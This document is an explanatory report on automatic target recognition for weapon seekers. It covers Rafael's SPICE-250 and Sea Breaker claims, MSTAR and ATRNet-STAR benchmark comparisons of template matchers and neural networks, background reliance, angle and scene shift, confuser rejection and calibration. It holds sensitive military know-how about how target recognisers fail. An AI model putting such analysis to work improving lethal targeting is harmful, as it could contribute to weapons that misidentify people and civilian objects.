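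These designs make it hard to draw a sharp line between the methods. Calling a seeker "learned" if any part of it was fitted to examples would group a single correlation filter, which an engineer can display as a small picture, with a deep network of millions of weights. Some deep networks also use correlation, so if that were enough to make a seeker a "template matcher", they would belong with the Tomahawk's scene-matching system. Neither label is much help in judging whether an engineer could foresee the seeker's mistakes, which depends more on how many fitted layers lie between the pixels and the decision, and on which component makes the final choice of target.

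A heat limit and a deep network differ as much as the comparison table suggests, although many designs lie between them.

### Weapons with announced learned recognition

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, has made some of the clearest public claims. In June 2019 it announced that it had tested and demonstrated automatic target recognition for the SPICE-250, a winged bomb (Valpolini, 2019, *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*). The design combines deep learning with scene matching. According to AIN's *Spice-250 Gets AI Update* (2019), deep learning lets the bomb's scene-matching algorithms learn a target's characteristics before the strike, and the pilot assigns a type of target before release.

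Gideon Weiss, a Rafael executive, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that flight tests had proved the recognition robust and that it was "mature for delivery". He also said that recognition is more reliable when the data used to model a target represent it more closely. Asked whether the bomb would choose another target if it could not find the one a person had selected, he said that depended on the users' policies and rules of engagement. C4ISRNET added that automatic selection of a second target might be offered as an upgrade if enough customers wanted it.

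About a year after the 2019 test, Weiss called the SPICE-250 "the first AI weapon" in FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*. The evidence that the company tested such a recogniser is reasonably good, but these reports give no error rates. C4ISRNET described the Spice family as operational with the Israeli Air Force, but the family includes older bombs, so the learned recogniser may not have been in service.

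Rafael announced the Sea Breaker missile in 2021. Its press text, carried in Naval News' *Rafael Unveils A New Long Range Guided Missile System, ‘Sea Breaker’*, attributes target recognition to "deep-learning and big data-based scene-matching" and calls the technology combat-proven. The text does not specify whether the deep learning or the older scene matching was proven in combat. A company source told the newspaper Israel Hayom (2021) that the missile could tell enemy targets from civilian ones, but this claim would need test results to support it.

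The same source called Sea Breaker "an autonomous missile" and said a person could stop the attack or change the target. The company said something similar about human control in C4ISRNET's *Rafael combines AI and automatic target recognition in new Sea Breaker missile* (2021). The ability to intervene does not show whether a person or the missile chose the ship.

Some headlines about AI missiles describe research that is much further from use. In August 2026, TechRadar's *AI system could make stealth fighter heat signatures easier to detect* reported that Chinese researchers had used AI to recognise simulated heat signatures of American stealth fighters with more than 90% accuracy. In *F-22 et F-35*, Guyot (2026) stressed that they had done so only in the laboratory and that considerable operational limits remained.

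## Benchmark comparisons of templates and neural networks

Researchers compare recognition methods by running them on the same labelled images and counting the correct answers. For radar images of ground vehicles, most use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public data set from a 1990s programme sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neural networks now score almost 100% on its standard test. They make fewer mistakes than the older methods on the same task, which is the best evidence that learned recognition is a better component in the same weapon.

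### How the MSTAR tests work

An aircraft collected the MSTAR images with a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from a sequence of echoes. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels with one vehicle in the middle, and each pixel covers about a foot of ground. The set includes ten types of military vehicle, such as the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck, seen from all sides.

In the standard test, researchers train a recogniser on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal) and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. With one version of each vehicle type, the test set has 2,425 images, by the counts in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020).

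Other tests, called extended conditions, make larger changes. Researchers may test at 30 or 45 degrees, use a different version of a vehicle, add noise, lower the image resolution or hide 10% to 50% of the target.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explained that such tests were needed because a recogniser that relies on measured signatures can handle only the situations in its reference database. The MSTAR programme aimed to advance an alternative in which software predicts how a target would look in a new situation.

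### A template matcher from 1997

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested a template matcher on images from the MSTAR programme. They stored 72 templates for each of ten vehicles, one for every five degrees of heading, and tested the matcher on six other vehicles, two each of three types in the library. One was a T-72 with fuel drums on the back, unlike the T-72 used for the templates.

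The matcher could also answer "unknown". It labelled about 96% of roughly 1,530 images of these six vehicles correctly and called 55 of them unknown. It gave the wrong type for only four. The T-72 with fuel drums accounted for 39 of the 55 unknowns. (The overall score that Novak and colleagues published was 93.9%, because they included two further vehicles that were not in the library.)

The earlier template test was in one respect harder than the later standard test, because the standard test uses the same individual vehicles in its training and test images. A network's 99% score on the standard test is therefore weak evidence that templates were bad at recognising vehicles in good conditions.

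The matcher needed sharp images, however. Its overall score was 93.9% at a resolution of 0.3 metres, 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at one metre. Sharpening the one-metre images with software raised their score to 73.4%, a gain of 28 percentage points with the same recognition method.

### Scores on the standard test

Zhou and colleagues collected published scores on the standard test. The traditional methods, from 2001 to 2015, scored between 90% and 97.2%. A-ConvNets, a 2016 network with only convolutional layers, scored 99.13%. A network from 2023 reached 99.64%, and one from 2025 reached 99.95%. On 2,425 images, these scores would mean 68 errors for the best traditional method, 21 for A-ConvNets and one for the 2025 network.

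The "traditional" category here covers a range of older methods, only some of which resemble a template library. It includes support vector machines, which also learn from examples but lack a deep network's many layers. The best traditional score came from the statistical method in *SAR ATR performance using a conditionally Gaussian model* (2001), which estimates a target's type and orientation together.

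The networks' lead also depends on how many versions of a vehicle the test includes. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared networks with sparse representation, a method that describes a new image as a combination of a few stored ones. Networks led by about four percentage points when the test included several versions of the T-72 and of another vehicle, but by only 0.7 points with one version of each. The survey's explanation is that networks keep the fine details that distinguish one version from another, while sparse representation loses them by shrinking the images.

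Small differences between scores near 100% mean little because researchers use different versions of the standard test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17. The test images are also public, so designers can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores often reflect tuning to this data set more than practical performance.

### Scores under extended conditions

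The table shows results that *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) gathered, mostly from the original papers.

| Method | Standard test | Versions of the T-72 | 30-degree depression angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90% | 78.5% | 81% |
| Conditionally Gaussian model | 97% | 77.3% | 80% |
| Traditional method from 2014 | 93.6% | Not given | 98.4% |
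| Traditional method from 2015 | 96.6% | Not given | 98.2% |
| Another neural network | 84.7% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| A-ConvNets | 99.1% | 95.4% | 96.1% |

A-ConvNets beat the conditionally Gaussian model by only two points on the standard test, but by 18 points on versions of the T-72 and 16 points at 30 degrees. If that pattern held generally, learned recognition would be more robust as well as more accurate.

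Other rows contradict this. The two traditional methods from 2014 and 2015 did better than A-ConvNets at 30 degrees, and the other neural network had the lowest score in the table on the standard test, so using a network did not guarantee good results. The 30-degree test usually has only three types of vehicle, which helps explain why some methods scored higher on it than on the standard test. The papers may also have used different vehicles, since Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 33 versions of the extended tests.

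Nearly every method did much worse at 45 degrees than at 30. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list 18 methods tested at both angles, most of them using sparse representation. Sixteen scored above 96% at 30 degrees, but 15 of the 18 scored between 69% and 78% at 45 degrees. The highest score at 30 degrees, 99.6%, came from Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's own combination of a network and sparse representation, which scored only 70.9% at 45 degrees. The highest score at 45 degrees was 91.7%.

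Overall, they found deep networks more robust under standard conditions and sparse representation more robust under extended ones. The shrinking that deprives sparse representation of fine detail also smooths out some of the changes that a new angle causes. But the result varied with the type of change. One network did best on unfamiliar versions of vehicles, and another scored 100% on coarser images.

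### A network that starts as a template matcher

Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning, because each team chose its own image preparation and training. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) came closer. It used a network whose first filters were templates, so before training the network did ordinary template matching.

Training then adjusted the templates to make the vehicle types easier to separate and changed how the network used the match scores. The trained network combines the scores for all ten types, whereas a template matcher picks the type with the highest score. A strong match with a wheeled vehicle, for example, can therefore count against the T-72 in the trained network.

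Masarik and colleagues trained the network on simulated radar images made from computer models of the vehicles and tested it on real MSTAR images. It labelled about 92% of them correctly, compared with about 79% for a template matcher that used the same simulated images on the same task.

This is good evidence for the "better component" view, but learning the templates may not explain the whole gain. The network also received an estimate of the vehicle's heading, which it used to favour templates near that angle. The plain template matcher simply compared the image with every template. A second network made the heading estimates, and it too beat a handcrafted method. It was within ten degrees for 96.3% of images, against 84.4% for software that looked for straight edges. (Both figures ignore confusion between the front and back of the vehicle.)

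The trained templates still looked like the targets, so an engineer could display them and recognise a vehicle. This makes the network much easier to inspect than most deep networks, so its results may not apply to less readable ones.

When Masarik and colleagues trained the same design on real images in the standard test, it scored 99.3%. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test images, which show the same individual vehicles on the same patch of ground, recorded on successive passes by the same radar. They found that a classifier could score above 70% using only the background. The programme's evaluators had recognised early on that independence between training and test images matters, and Ross and Mossing (1999) discuss it in an account of the evaluation methods.

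Handcrafted steps can also improve a network's score. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher trained more than 30 networks, most of them designed for ordinary photo recognition, on simulated images of MSTAR vehicles and tested them on real ones. The networks generally did better when he prepared the images with methods made for radar, especially one earlier used in template matching. That method keeps the 400 brightest pixels and rounds their brightness to six levels. Without such a step, a few very bright reflections had too much influence on the networks' weights.

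### Thermal images

The US Army's night-vision directorate produced a comparable set of thermal videos. It filmed ten vehicles driving in circles, and two people walking, at distances from one to five kilometres. It filmed the vehicles both by day and at night.

Safdar and colleagues modified the general-purpose detector YOLOv5s to make their own, YOLOatr. The table compares the mean average precision of the two after training at ranges of up to 2.5 kilometres.

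| Detector | Same distances as training | 3 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

The changes in YOLOatr, which included an extra output for small objects, made almost no difference at familiar distances but added 11 points at 3 kilometres.

Safdar and colleagues also report results from Cuellar and Mahalanobis, who trained detectors on vehicles 4 to 4.5 kilometres away. Two general-purpose networks scored 94% and 96% at those distances, but less than 4% at 5 kilometres. These detectors only had to find a vehicle, not identify its type. A network that Cuellar and Mahalanobis designed for small moving vehicles scored 95% at 5 kilometres, so the drop does not affect all networks. YOLOatr scored 78% in the same comparison.

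There is less evidence on correlation filters. Safdar and colleagues cite, without giving the scores, a 2019 comparison by Mahalanobis and McIntosh of a correlation filter and a neural detector, Faster R-CNN, on the Army data. They do report a score for a neural network by McIntosh and colleagues that uses filters calculated to make targets stand out from clutter. After training at 1 to 2 kilometres, it scored 83% at 2.5 to 3.5 kilometres, against 85.5% for YOLOatr. Both systems are neural networks, so the small gap between them does not show how a correlation filter would perform by itself.

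The thermal results therefore mainly show how distance affects the performance of different networks. They include no comparison like that of Masarik and colleagues, who measured 79% for templates and 92% for a network on radar images.

### From labelled images to complete seekers

None of these comparisons tests a complete seeker. In MSTAR, someone has already found the vehicle and centred it in the image. The data set includes one object that could serve as a decoy, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that most researchers leave it out. The usual score is therefore the share of vehicles labelled correctly. It does not count false alarms, so a recogniser with a perfect score might still mistake a shed for a tank.

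Novak and colleagues tested the detection stages as well as the template matcher. They used radar images of about 30 square kilometres of countryside and buildings, along with images of the test vehicles. The first stage detected 95% of the vehicles but also produced 905 false detections. The second stage cut these to 30, and the template matcher cut them to three. After template matching, the system detected about 80% of the vehicles.

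At three false alarms per 30 square kilometres, a weapon searching 100 square kilometres would wrongly accept about ten objects. SAIP was a ground system that passed its results to human analysts, who could reject the mistakes, but a weapon that selected its own targets would have no such check.

A seeker also has to recognise the target while moving towards it, usually within seconds, and keep steering as the image changes. Still images of centred vehicles do not test this. Rafael's flight tests of the SPICE-250 used a complete weapon, but the public reports include no comparison with an older seeker.

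A high score on MSTAR also does not establish that a classifier would recognise the same tank in another field, because the classifier can use the background in the images. Zhou and colleagues list ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of vehicle, among the larger collections that should allow better tests.

MSTAR's tests also don't include an opponent trying to avoid recognition. Researchers simulate a partly hidden vehicle by altering an existing image, but a real crew can choose what to cover and may hide the parts that matter most to recognition.

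In an older review, Ratches, of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that target recognition fell well short of military requirements, mainly because targets were hard to find in realistic environments. He also blamed limits on sharing classified data, which made it harder for academic researchers to contribute new ideas.

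## Tests with changed backgrounds, angles and scenes

A classifier can score above 70% on MSTAR using only the background, so the near-perfect scores on that data set may come partly from the ground around the vehicles. Such background is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the target. Relying on it can cause errors under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Researchers have measured reliance on background and errors under distribution shift by hiding parts of images, or by changing the scene or viewing angle between training and testing.

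### Tests with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a neural network, ConvNeXt-Small, on several versions of the same radar images. One version was the whole image. Another covered the vehicle with a black square, leaving only the background, and a third blacked out everything outside the square. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so it did not indicate the vehicle's size. The network was pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya ran each test three times and averaged the results.

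Besides MSTAR, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a set of about 97,000 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Liu, Li and colleagues (*ATRNet-STAR*, 2025) built it at China's National University of Defense Technology to replace MSTAR, whose conditions they considered too ideal. They recorded cars, buses and trucks with a drone-mounted radar in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. The table shows Shaya's results when the training and test images came from similar conditions.

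| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square covered the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, but the network still classified the vehicle correctly in almost three-quarters of the images. With a smaller square, which left more of the nearby ground visible, its accuracy was 74.9%. The background far from the vehicle was therefore nearly as informative as the background close to it.

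The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not centred, so the network might also have used their position to identify their type. To check this, Shaya gave the network only the position of the black square, with no radar data. The network scored 5.2%, so position explains little of the 63.3% score.

Radar shadows could explain more of it. A shadow is the dark strip behind a vehicle where the radar beam does not reach, and its shape depends on the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck three metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long. The square on ATRNet-STAR reached only five or six metres from its centre, so part of the shadow could show. The square on MSTAR reached about 10 metres, enough to hide most or all of a typical tank's shadow, though the end of a tall truck's might still show. The MSTAR result is therefore better evidence that the network can identify vehicles from the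 ground around them.

These tests measure how much information the background contains, but not how much a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. Two earlier MSTAR studies, which Shaya summarises, come closer to measuring that use. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) mapped which pixels most influenced a network that scored 97.6%, and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. Belloni and colleagues (2021) took a classifier that scored 98% on whole images and blacked out the background. Its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored when they hid the vehicle instead.

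The 33% figure probably overstates the classifier's dependence on the ground, because a vehicle surrounded by black was also unlike anything in its training data. Shaya's network scored 98.5% on such images after training on them. A network can therefore learn to recognise the vehicle without the ground, but ordinary training does not penalise it for using the ground. Geng and colleagues gave the test vehicles different backgrounds instead of black ones, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

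### Whether templates share the problem

Researchers noticed the problem with MSTAR's backgrounds long before deep networks became common. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) found that several recognition methods scored highly by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned that the scores might not carry over to real conditions.

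Those papers appeared more than a decade before A-ConvNets, so deep learning cannot be the only cause, and at least part of the problem comes from the data. But Shaya does not specify whether any of the methods was a template matcher, and many methods of that period also learned from examples. The summary therefore does not show whether a template library had the same problem.

A small example of template matching shows that it could. The template has three rows of four pixels, with the vehicle in the middle row and ground above and below it. Each pixel has a brightness of 20 or 80. The table gives the normalised cross-correlation between the template and three images, first for all 12 pixels and then for only the four vehicle pixels.

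| Image | Pixel rows | Score with ground | Score without ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vehicle, same ground | 80 80 20 20 / 80 20 80 20 / 80 80 20 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Different vehicle, same ground | 80 80 20 20 / 80 20 20 80 / 80 80 20 20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Same vehicle, different ground | 80 20 20 80 / 80 20 80 20 / 80 20 20 80 | 0.33 | 1 |

With the ground included, the wrong vehicle on familiar ground scores twice as high as the right vehicle on unfamiliar ground. Two-thirds of the template's pixels are ground, and the template cannot separate them from the vehicle pixels. Real vehicles usually stand out more than these do, which reduces the effect.

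Cutting the ground out of the template solves the problem in this example. Engineers can see the ground in a stored picture, but they need an experiment like Shaya's to find out whether a network uses it. Even with the ground removed, the seeker has to line up the vehicle's outline correctly in the new image, and a nearby wall or tree can still hide part of the vehicle or add reflections to it. Engineers can also train a network on cut-out vehicles.

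*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about bias in training data, cites a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues that compared an older classifier with a deep network on ordinary photographs. The older classifier, which used handcrafted image features, recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the horse pictures. The deep network, trained on the same collection, used the correct parts of the horse, but it may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them. The older classifier had also learned from examples, so the study suggests that relying on such cues is not specific to deep networks, but it is not evidence about template matching.

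### New scenes

A background cue is harmless as long as the background stays the same, so Liu and colleagues tested networks on new backgrounds. They trained ten networks to recognize vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in city, factory and woodland scenes, where buildings and trees can hide vehicles and add reflections.

The ten networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6%, compared with 76.4% to 96.4% when training and test images came from the same mixture of scenes. Woodland was the hardest scene, and seven of the ten scored below 7% there. The best network overall, HDANet, was also trained to separate the vehicle from its background, which suggests that the background contributed to the low scores.

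Shaya tested this explanation by repeating the scene change with parts of the images blacked out.

| What the network received | New images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network's accuracy rose by eight percentage points overall when Shaya removed most of the background, and it improved in all three scenes. The background was therefore causing some of the network's errors.

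Removing most of the background, however, recovered only a small part of the loss. Accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% when the scene changed. Trees and buildings that hide or distort the vehicle probably account for much of that drop. Ground left inside the square may account for another part. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of what the network received as "vehicle" was still ground. A tighter cut might have helped more.

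The 22.8% figure would be a poor forecast of a weapon's performance. The 40 types include many similar cars and trucks, and confusing two models of small car counts as much as confusing a car with a bus. A seeker that only had to separate tanks from civilian vehicles might do much better. Liu and colleagues did not test a template matcher, so their results show that networks are fragile when the scene changes, but not whether they are more fragile than templates.

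Learning from many more radar images did not appear to make a network concentrate on the vehicle when Shaya tested SARATR-X. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that engineers then adapt to particular tasks. Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, but on the background alone SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%. On ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X scored 67.5% on the background alone and ConvNeXt 63.3%.

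This difference would not have appeared in the ordinary benchmark score. Shaya suggests that a network may learn a lot about terrain texture by filling in missing parts of radar images, but has not tested the idea. The foundation model also did poorly on whole images from the new scenes, scoring 16.8% against 22.8% for ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for the foundation model and 16.5% for ConvNeXt, so the ranking seems to depend on training.

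### New viewing angles

In a second experiment, Shaya tested how well networks identify vehicles at depression angles missing from their training data. ATRNet-STAR has images at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network on the remaining angles. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, so those trained on more angles did not have more data.

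| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% | 37% to 73% |
| 30 degrees | 39% | 30% to 47% |
| 45 degrees | 26% | 22% to 30% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Scores were much lower when the test angle differed from the training angle by 15 degrees, and they fell another 13 to 18 points with each further 15 degrees.

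Training on images from more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees. Replacing half of its training images with images from 60 degrees, so that the test angle lay between the two training angles, left the score at 71.3%. Using 15-degree images for that half instead lowered the score to 63.9%, because the network then had fewer images from the most useful angle. More angles might help if they came with more images, but Shaya did not test this.

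The networks generalised least well to the steepest angle, 60 degrees, where none scored above 41.6% without training images from that angle. Shaya suggests that shadows, the strongest reflections and layover (a distortion in which the top of an object appears shifted towards the radar) all change fastest at steep angles. Geometry supports this explanation for layover but not for shadows. The shadow of a vehicle two metres high shrinks by four metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but by less than one metre between 45 and 60. Its layover grows by about 0.6 metres over the first interval and 1.5 metres over the second.

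Older recognition methods are also sensitive to angle. In Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's survey, most of the methods that did much worse at 45 degrees than at 30 used sparse representation. Much of the difficulty therefore probably comes from how radar images change with angle, whatever the method.

Changes in a vehicle's heading cause the same kind of trouble. Liu and colleagues trained their ten networks on headings within a 60-degree arc and tested them on all other headings, where the networks scored between 14.9% and 29%. A template library with the same gap would have no matching entry for most of those headings.

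Networks performed much better under some changes to the radar itself, a difference that a single "robustness" score would hide. The best one scored 89.2% when the test images came from a different radar frequency band, and 84.6% when the polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) changed.

The angle from which an aircraft's or missile's sensor views the ground is usually known. Shaya proposes that software should compare this angle with the nearest one in the library for each possible vehicle type, and refer the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. The same check would work for templates. A weapon that searches without an analyst would have to reject the object instead, so it would miss more real targets.

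### Thermal images from other collections

Most imaging seekers use heat or visible light rather than this kind of radar, so it matters whether the problem also appears in thermal images. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), Pang, Zhao and colleagues trained 14 networks to find small objects in thermal images. They trained each network on one of three public datasets at a time and tested it on all three.

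Their results for DNANet, one of the better networks, show where the errors appeared. The table gives its results on the IRSTD1k collection after training on each of the three collections.

| Training collection | Targets detected | Falsely marked pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k | 91% | 14 |
| SIRST | 91% | 67 |
| NUDT | 85% | 76 |

After training on SIRST, DNANet detected as many real targets as before, but the area it falsely marked as targets was almost five times as large. The falsely marked area also increased for 12 of the other 13 networks. This kind of failure would be dangerous in a weapon because a force that counted only the targets its seeker found would not notice the problem.

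Training on one collection of images and testing on another did not always reduce accuracy so much. On the SIRST images, DNANet outlined targets nearly as accurately after training on IRSTD1k as after training on SIRST. However, the networks only had to find small objects, not classify them, and Pang and colleagues did not test older methods.

### The US Air Force test

An American military trial produced a similar failure, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described publicly in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe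 about 25 percent of the time".

The 90% in the headline was the algorithm's own confidence in its answers, although the headline suggests that the Air Force had measured it as a success rate. The algorithm was therefore both inaccurate and badly calibrated, and Simpson considered the false confidence more worrying. He did not blame the algorithm, saying that the Air Force had "fed it the wrong training data".

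Simpson's figure is weak evidence as a measurement because it is approximate, the number of images behind it is not given, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. It is close to the 26% that Shaya found for a 45-degree gap, but the tasks differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

A large change of angle usually lowers all of a template matcher's scores, so a matcher with an acceptance threshold might have rejected the missiles instead of naming them with high confidence. Simpson's account does not include a comparison with a template matcher. The newer and more detailed results from Shaya, Liu and Pang come from public image collections, so they cannot show whether military recognisers have improved since 2021.

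Radar researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. In the 2026 version of their review, Zhou and colleagues say that a working system must, among other things, generalise to unseen imaging conditions and different sensors, and that use in real operational environments is still challenging.

### The story of the tanks and the weather

People often cite a much older story instead of this evidence. According to the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it worked perfectly until the researchers tried new photographs. They then realised that all the pictures with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

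This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on which pictures were sunny. None can be traced to an original report. Many later versions follow the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told the story in 1992 in an article with Stuart Dreyfus and again in a book. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* points out that the article calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. The book repeats it in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend.

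The story probably began with a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He suggested that it might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay connects this talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were developing a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the system had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their image processing also emphasised edges and removed differences in overall brightness, which makes the mistake Fredkin suggested unlikely.

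The essay argues that a modern network would rarely fail in this way, because engineers now normalise image brightness, randomly alter the training pictures, and start with networks already trained on large photo collections. The argument is good for overall brightness but does not extend to every spurious feature. Shaya took all three precautions, and the network still learned to identify vehicles from the ground around them.

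The essay also argues that such biases seldom make a recogniser useless. It cites Torralba and Efros (2011), who found that a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one photo collection to another. That classifier, a support vector machine, kept more than half of its original score, while Shaya's network kept less than a quarter when moved from open ground to cities, factories and woodland.

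## Tests with objects outside the target library

The scene and angle tests used only vehicle types that the networks had trained on. A weapon that searches an area will also come across buses, tractors and new military vehicles for which it has no template or training picture. Open-set recognition is classification that can also return "none of the known types". Test engineers use "confuser" for a vehicle that the recogniser should reject.

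Whether an object counts as unknown depends on how engineers define the library. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into one "vehicle" class, which made it easier to use a military setting to test models trained on civilian pictures. A seeker with that single class would count a bus as a correct match, and no method of rejecting unknown objects would prevent this.

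### Template matchers and confuser vehicles

A template matcher can reject an object when nothing in its library matches well. Novak and colleagues tested this in 1997 with two vehicles outside their ten-type library, the HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and the M35 truck.

| Image resolution | HMMWV images rejected | M35 images rejected | Library vehicles wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | 77% | 98% | 4% |
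| 0.5 metres | 25% | 95% | 3% |
| 1 metre | 9% | 69% | 5% |

Among the sharpest images, the matcher rejected 438 of the 499 that showed confusers. Of the 61 it accepted, 57 showed the HMMWV, and it labelled 37 of those as an M113 armoured personnel carrier. The M35 was easy to reject, so a test with only that truck would have made the matcher look almost perfect.

At 0.5 metres, the matcher still labelled about 92% of the library vehicles correctly, but it also accepted three-quarters of the HMMWV images as library vehicles. Accuracy on known vehicles therefore does not reliably predict how a template matcher will treat unknown ones.

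Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, wrote that no earlier work on correlation filters of their kind had addressed confuser rejection. They tuned their filters with images of confusers and clutter. Two years later, in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, they tuned the filters without such images. The later test is more realistic because engineers can't collect images of every object a weapon might encounter.

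Learned classifiers have also done better than templates on this task. In *Synthetic aperture radar automatic target recognition with three strategies of learning*, Zhao, Principe and colleagues (2000) found that their classifiers beat standard template matching on MSTAR and reported a significant improvement in rejecting confusers. These models were small and predated deep learning, but the result is evidence against the idea that templates are always safer with unknown objects.

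### Vehicles missing from part of the library

A network that ends in softmax assigns every unknown object to a known class unless engineers add a way to reject it. Shaya tested a milder version of this problem, in which the network was trained on images of every vehicle type, but for some types none of the images were from the angle used in the test.

Shaya divided the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR into four groups of ten and removed one group at a time from the training images taken at the test angle. The ten types in that group had 230 training images each, all from another angle. The other 30 types also had 230 each, split equally between the two angles. For comparison, Shaya used networks trained without any images from the test angle.

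| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when every type is missing at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the others are present | Accuracy on the 30 types that are present | Images of missing types given the name of a present type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 30 degrees | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 45 degrees | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

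At a 45-degree gap, adding images of other vehicles at the test angle cut accuracy on the missing types from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% in one group. The network labeled 89.5% of the missing types' images as a vehicle it had trained on at that angle, compared with about 75% expected from uniform guessing.

Shaya attributes this to the network having learned to treat the look of a steep angle as evidence for the 30 types it had trained on at that angle. A force that tested the network only on those 30 types would measure 68.6% accuracy and miss the problem.

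Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted only the labels, so it doesn't show how many of the errors a confidence threshold would have caught. The network also had no "unknown" option, and Shaya tried only three pairs of angles.

A template library with the same gap could fail in a similar way. The vehicle's own templates would match poorly at the new angle, and another vehicle's templates, made at that angle, might score higher. However, adding the other vehicle's templates would not change the first vehicle's own match score, and the matcher could still reject the object if every score was low. Shaya did not test templates, so the size of the effect in template matching is unknown.

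### Calibration

A confidence threshold is easier to choose if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated network labels 100 images with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels are correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Engineers sort $n$ test images into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

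$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share labelled correctly, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. Suppose a network labels 800 images with 95% average confidence and gets 90% right, and labels another 200 with 60% average confidence and gets 50% right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and their weighted average is 6. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser, with about 90% confidence and 25% accuracy, had a gap of about 65 points.

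Temperature scaling is a simple correction in which engineers divide all of the network's scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the number that makes the confidence fit best on labelled images held back from training. With a temperature of 2, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for tank, truck and car become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence in "tank" drops from 87% to 67%, but the label stays the same.

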